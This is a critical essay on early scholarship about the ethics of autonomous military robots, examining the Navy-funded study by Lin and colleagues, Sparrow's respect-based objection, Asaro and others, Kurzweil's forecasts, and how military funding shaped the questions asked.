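Lin and colleagues asked whether allowing robots that make ethical decisions might affront human dignity, and whether handing this responsibility to machines would cross a threshold and inevitably lead to catastrophe. They answered both questions together, writing that without more detail such worries appear to commit the "slippery slope" fallacy.

That answer suits the second question, which is about what might happen later, but not the first. Someone who thinks it degrading for a machine to decide who dies objects to the first such killing, whether or not anything worse follows. The authors also asked about the existence of robots that make ethical decisions, but the stronger objection concerns the person the robot kills.

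They had the material for a better discussion. Their chapter on programming quotes Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means, and connects it with respect and human dignity. But they considered it as a rule engineers might give a robot, and did not ask whether an army that sends the robot might itself break the rule.

Sparrow did consider the army. He argued that respect for the enemy requires someone to answer for each death, and he drew on a 1972 article by the philosopher Thomas Nagel to support this. Asaro included the "dehumanization" of lethal decisions in the subtitle of his 2012 article.

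Sparrow made respect his central objection in *Robots and Respect*, published in 2016. Following Nagel, he argued that soldiers must treat even their enemies as people, which includes considering whether each one is a legitimate target. When a robot selects the target, nobody seems to do this. But Sparrow also pointed out that if the robot is only a tool, the officer who launched it does the killing, and officers already launch missiles at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away without knowing who is there. If those officers can respect the people they target, it is hard to see why an officer who launches a robot could not.

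Sparrow therefore relied on social convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Societies partly decide which acts express contempt. Sparrow cited a survey that found strong hostility to letting robots kill people, and concluded that using robots to kill would be disrespectful in this sense. Arkin and Moshkina's much earlier survey is consistent with this.

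An argument from convention is vulnerable because conventions change. If people got used to killer robots, as they have to cruise missiles, this objection would lose most of its force. Sparrow would then have to return to the stronger argument, which he had found doubtful.

### Whose soldiers come home

The Navy study opens with an image of "our soldiers" returning home in flag-draped coffins, which robots could prevent. The phrase "our soldiers" would mean something different to an Afghan villager, but it was easy to reuse in an allied country. Homan (2011) quoted the passage in a speech published by the Dutch institute Clingendael to explain why some politicians and soldiers were enthusiastic about robots.

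Lin and colleagues kept to this point of view throughout. They set aside the question of whether ethics varies between cultures, because the US military's code would be the standard for "our robots" anyway. They also thought it more urgent to solve the problems of military robots because the machines might later enter civilian life. They wrote that a robot that killed a small child at home would probably have greater repercussions than one that killed a non-combatant "in some faraway conflict". This is probably correct as a prediction about American politics, but it is an odd reason for urgency, because the people in the faraway conflict would face the danger first.

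They did discuss how other people might react to the robots. They noted that occupied populations might not trust robots patrolling their streets, which would make a lasting peace harder, but expected such worries to "soon ease" because robots would not rape, loot or taunt people, and designers could make peacekeeping robots look friendly. These are real advantages over badly behaved troops. But people may also object to robots because they object to the occupation, and a friendlier design would not address that objection.

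The authors also warned that an enemy facing swift and demoralising defeats might turn to more desperate tactics, such as seeking nuclear or biochemical weapons. They took the weaker side's choices seriously, though mainly as a danger to Americans. They were more self-critical about proliferation. They considered the argument that the United States should develop the robots first because it occupies "the higher moral ground", and replied that every nation thinks this about itself.

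The charge is much less fair to the other founding authors. Singer interviewed Iraqi insurgents, Alston wrote that poorer countries would suffer more of the harm, and Sparrow insisted that the relatives of dead enemies deserve an explanation. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow also answered the argument that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone attacks to operations by their own army. He called this consent coerced, because both options put people in danger from armed forces. Their preference is still some evidence of which method does less harm, but it does not give anyone permission to attack them.

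The anthropologist Lucy Suchman later raised a related problem in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020). She distinguished how precisely a weapon hits its designated target from whether the attacker was right to designate it. An army can measure precision from its own records, but it often needs to hear from people on the ground to check whether the designation was right.

### Kurzweil's dates

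Sparrow and the Navy study both cite the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, but neither accepts his forecasts uncritically. Sparrow's argument needed the idea of truly autonomous machines, which he took partly from Kurzweil, and he admitted in a note that if he was exaggerating what the machines could do, he was "at least not alone in this". But he thought the difficulty of holding machines responsible was itself a reason to think full autonomy was further away than some writers claimed.

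Lin and colleagues reported Kurzweil's prediction that by 2029 machines would claim to be conscious and people would largely accept this. They used it mostly to argue that ethicists could leave robot rights for later, since even an optimist did not expect robots to demand rights before the 2020s. They also cited him for the point that complex programs can behave in ways nobody programmed, a point that does not depend on human-level AI.

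While studying the history of brain models, Asaro reviewed a book that made such forecasts, by Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected minds to escape their physical machinery. Asaro found its speculations "pretty wild", and this led him to study robots as physical objects that could harm people.

Dumouchel makes a broader version of the charge, objecting to doing ethics in advance at all. He argues that attention to future robots has distracted people from regulating the weapons armies already use. The campaign's history supports him, since it dropped the Berlin Statement's limits on remotely controlled drones from its aims. He also quotes the French scholar Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who wrote that a ban on a weapon that does not yet exist is bound to fail. That claim goes too far, as the ban on blinding lasers shows.

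### Who paid for the questions

Sparrow wrote in 2007 that a recent survey of leading robotics research had found military funding at almost every laboratory in Europe and the United States. This money supported the hopeful projects and also gave critics something to write about. Sparrow (2010) recalled that he wrote "Killer Robots" partly because he saw a real danger that military robots would blur responsibility for killing.

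The Navy study's framing is the best evidence that funding shaped it. Lin and colleagues promise in their preface to present "the presumptive case for the use of autonomous military robotics", so they treat objections as risks for the military to manage. They also wanted to head off a public backlash "that serves no one's interests", though a backlash would serve the interests of anyone who wanted to stop the robots, including people who might otherwise be their targets.

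The authors discussed Sharkey's warning that the military might use ethicists as cover, which a sponsor might have preferred them to omit. But their test of the military's sincerity was the level of funding, and a critic could take a large grant to the authors as a sign of the Navy's influence over them rather than its sincerity.

Asaro, who had worked on the Navy project, thought philosophers had to consider whether their own work could help justify "some terrible new weapon". He also raised questions the study had not pursued. He asked why anyone would invest in improving robots' ethical decisions when humans already made far better ones and could improve further. He suggested that aid to poor regions where terrorism thrives might undermine support for terrorists more efficiently than a show of military superiority.

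Military funding can explain only part of the omission. A naval research office is unlikely to pay for a study of whether foreign aid would work better than its robots. But philosophers without military funding were free to write one, and most of them also focused on the machines. Singer complained that robot ethicists in general paid too little attention to the people who decide what to build.
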